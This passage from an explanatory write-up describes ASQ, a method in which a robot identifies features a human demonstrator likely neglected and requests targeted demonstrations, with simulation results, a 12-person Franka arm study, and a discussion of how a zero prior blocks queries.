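Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$, and $o_i$ is 0 if the feature belongs to $U$ and 1 otherwise. Simulated demonstrators, some of whom ignore the feature, show how much variance to expect in each case. The robot then names the features the demonstrator most likely neglected, says it is uncertain about them, and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.

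When ASQ learns from the combined data, it gives each set of demonstrations a high rationality only for the features that set covers. What it learns about laptop distance therefore comes mostly from the new demonstrations, which have little effect on the other features. In simulation, ASQ needed fewer new demonstrations to recover the reward than a method that asked about random features.

Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm, giving three new demonstrations per task under each of three conditions, in which the robot named the neglected feature, showed the path it would currently take, or gave no guidance. The demonstrations given after the robot named the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those given after it showed its path made the reward worse by 0.016, and those given without guidance made it worse by 0.018.

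Most of the benefit came from knowing what the new demonstrations were about. When the researchers ignored this and weighted all the demonstrations equally, the named-feature condition also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Participants who had only watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem.

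Hearing the feature's name did not make the work significantly easier, and each demonstration took about 15 seconds in every condition. Five participants preferred hearing the name, five preferred watching the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show what happens when it names the wrong one.

ASQ's weak point for an unusual owner is its prior, $P(U)$, which GPT-5.2's labels set to zero for any set of neglected features that includes the apple. Suppose the cup's distance from the apple varies in a way that is 20 times as likely if the owner neglected that distance as if the owner controlled it. A prior probability of 10% that the apple is a neglected feature would rise to 69%, and the robot would ask, but a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

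A robot that kept such features would ask about some that the owner doesn't care about, since indifference also produces a wide spread. Merker and colleagues suggest asking first whether a feature matters and collecting demonstrations only if it does. An owner who doesn't care about the apple would then answer in a few seconds and not have to guide the arm again.
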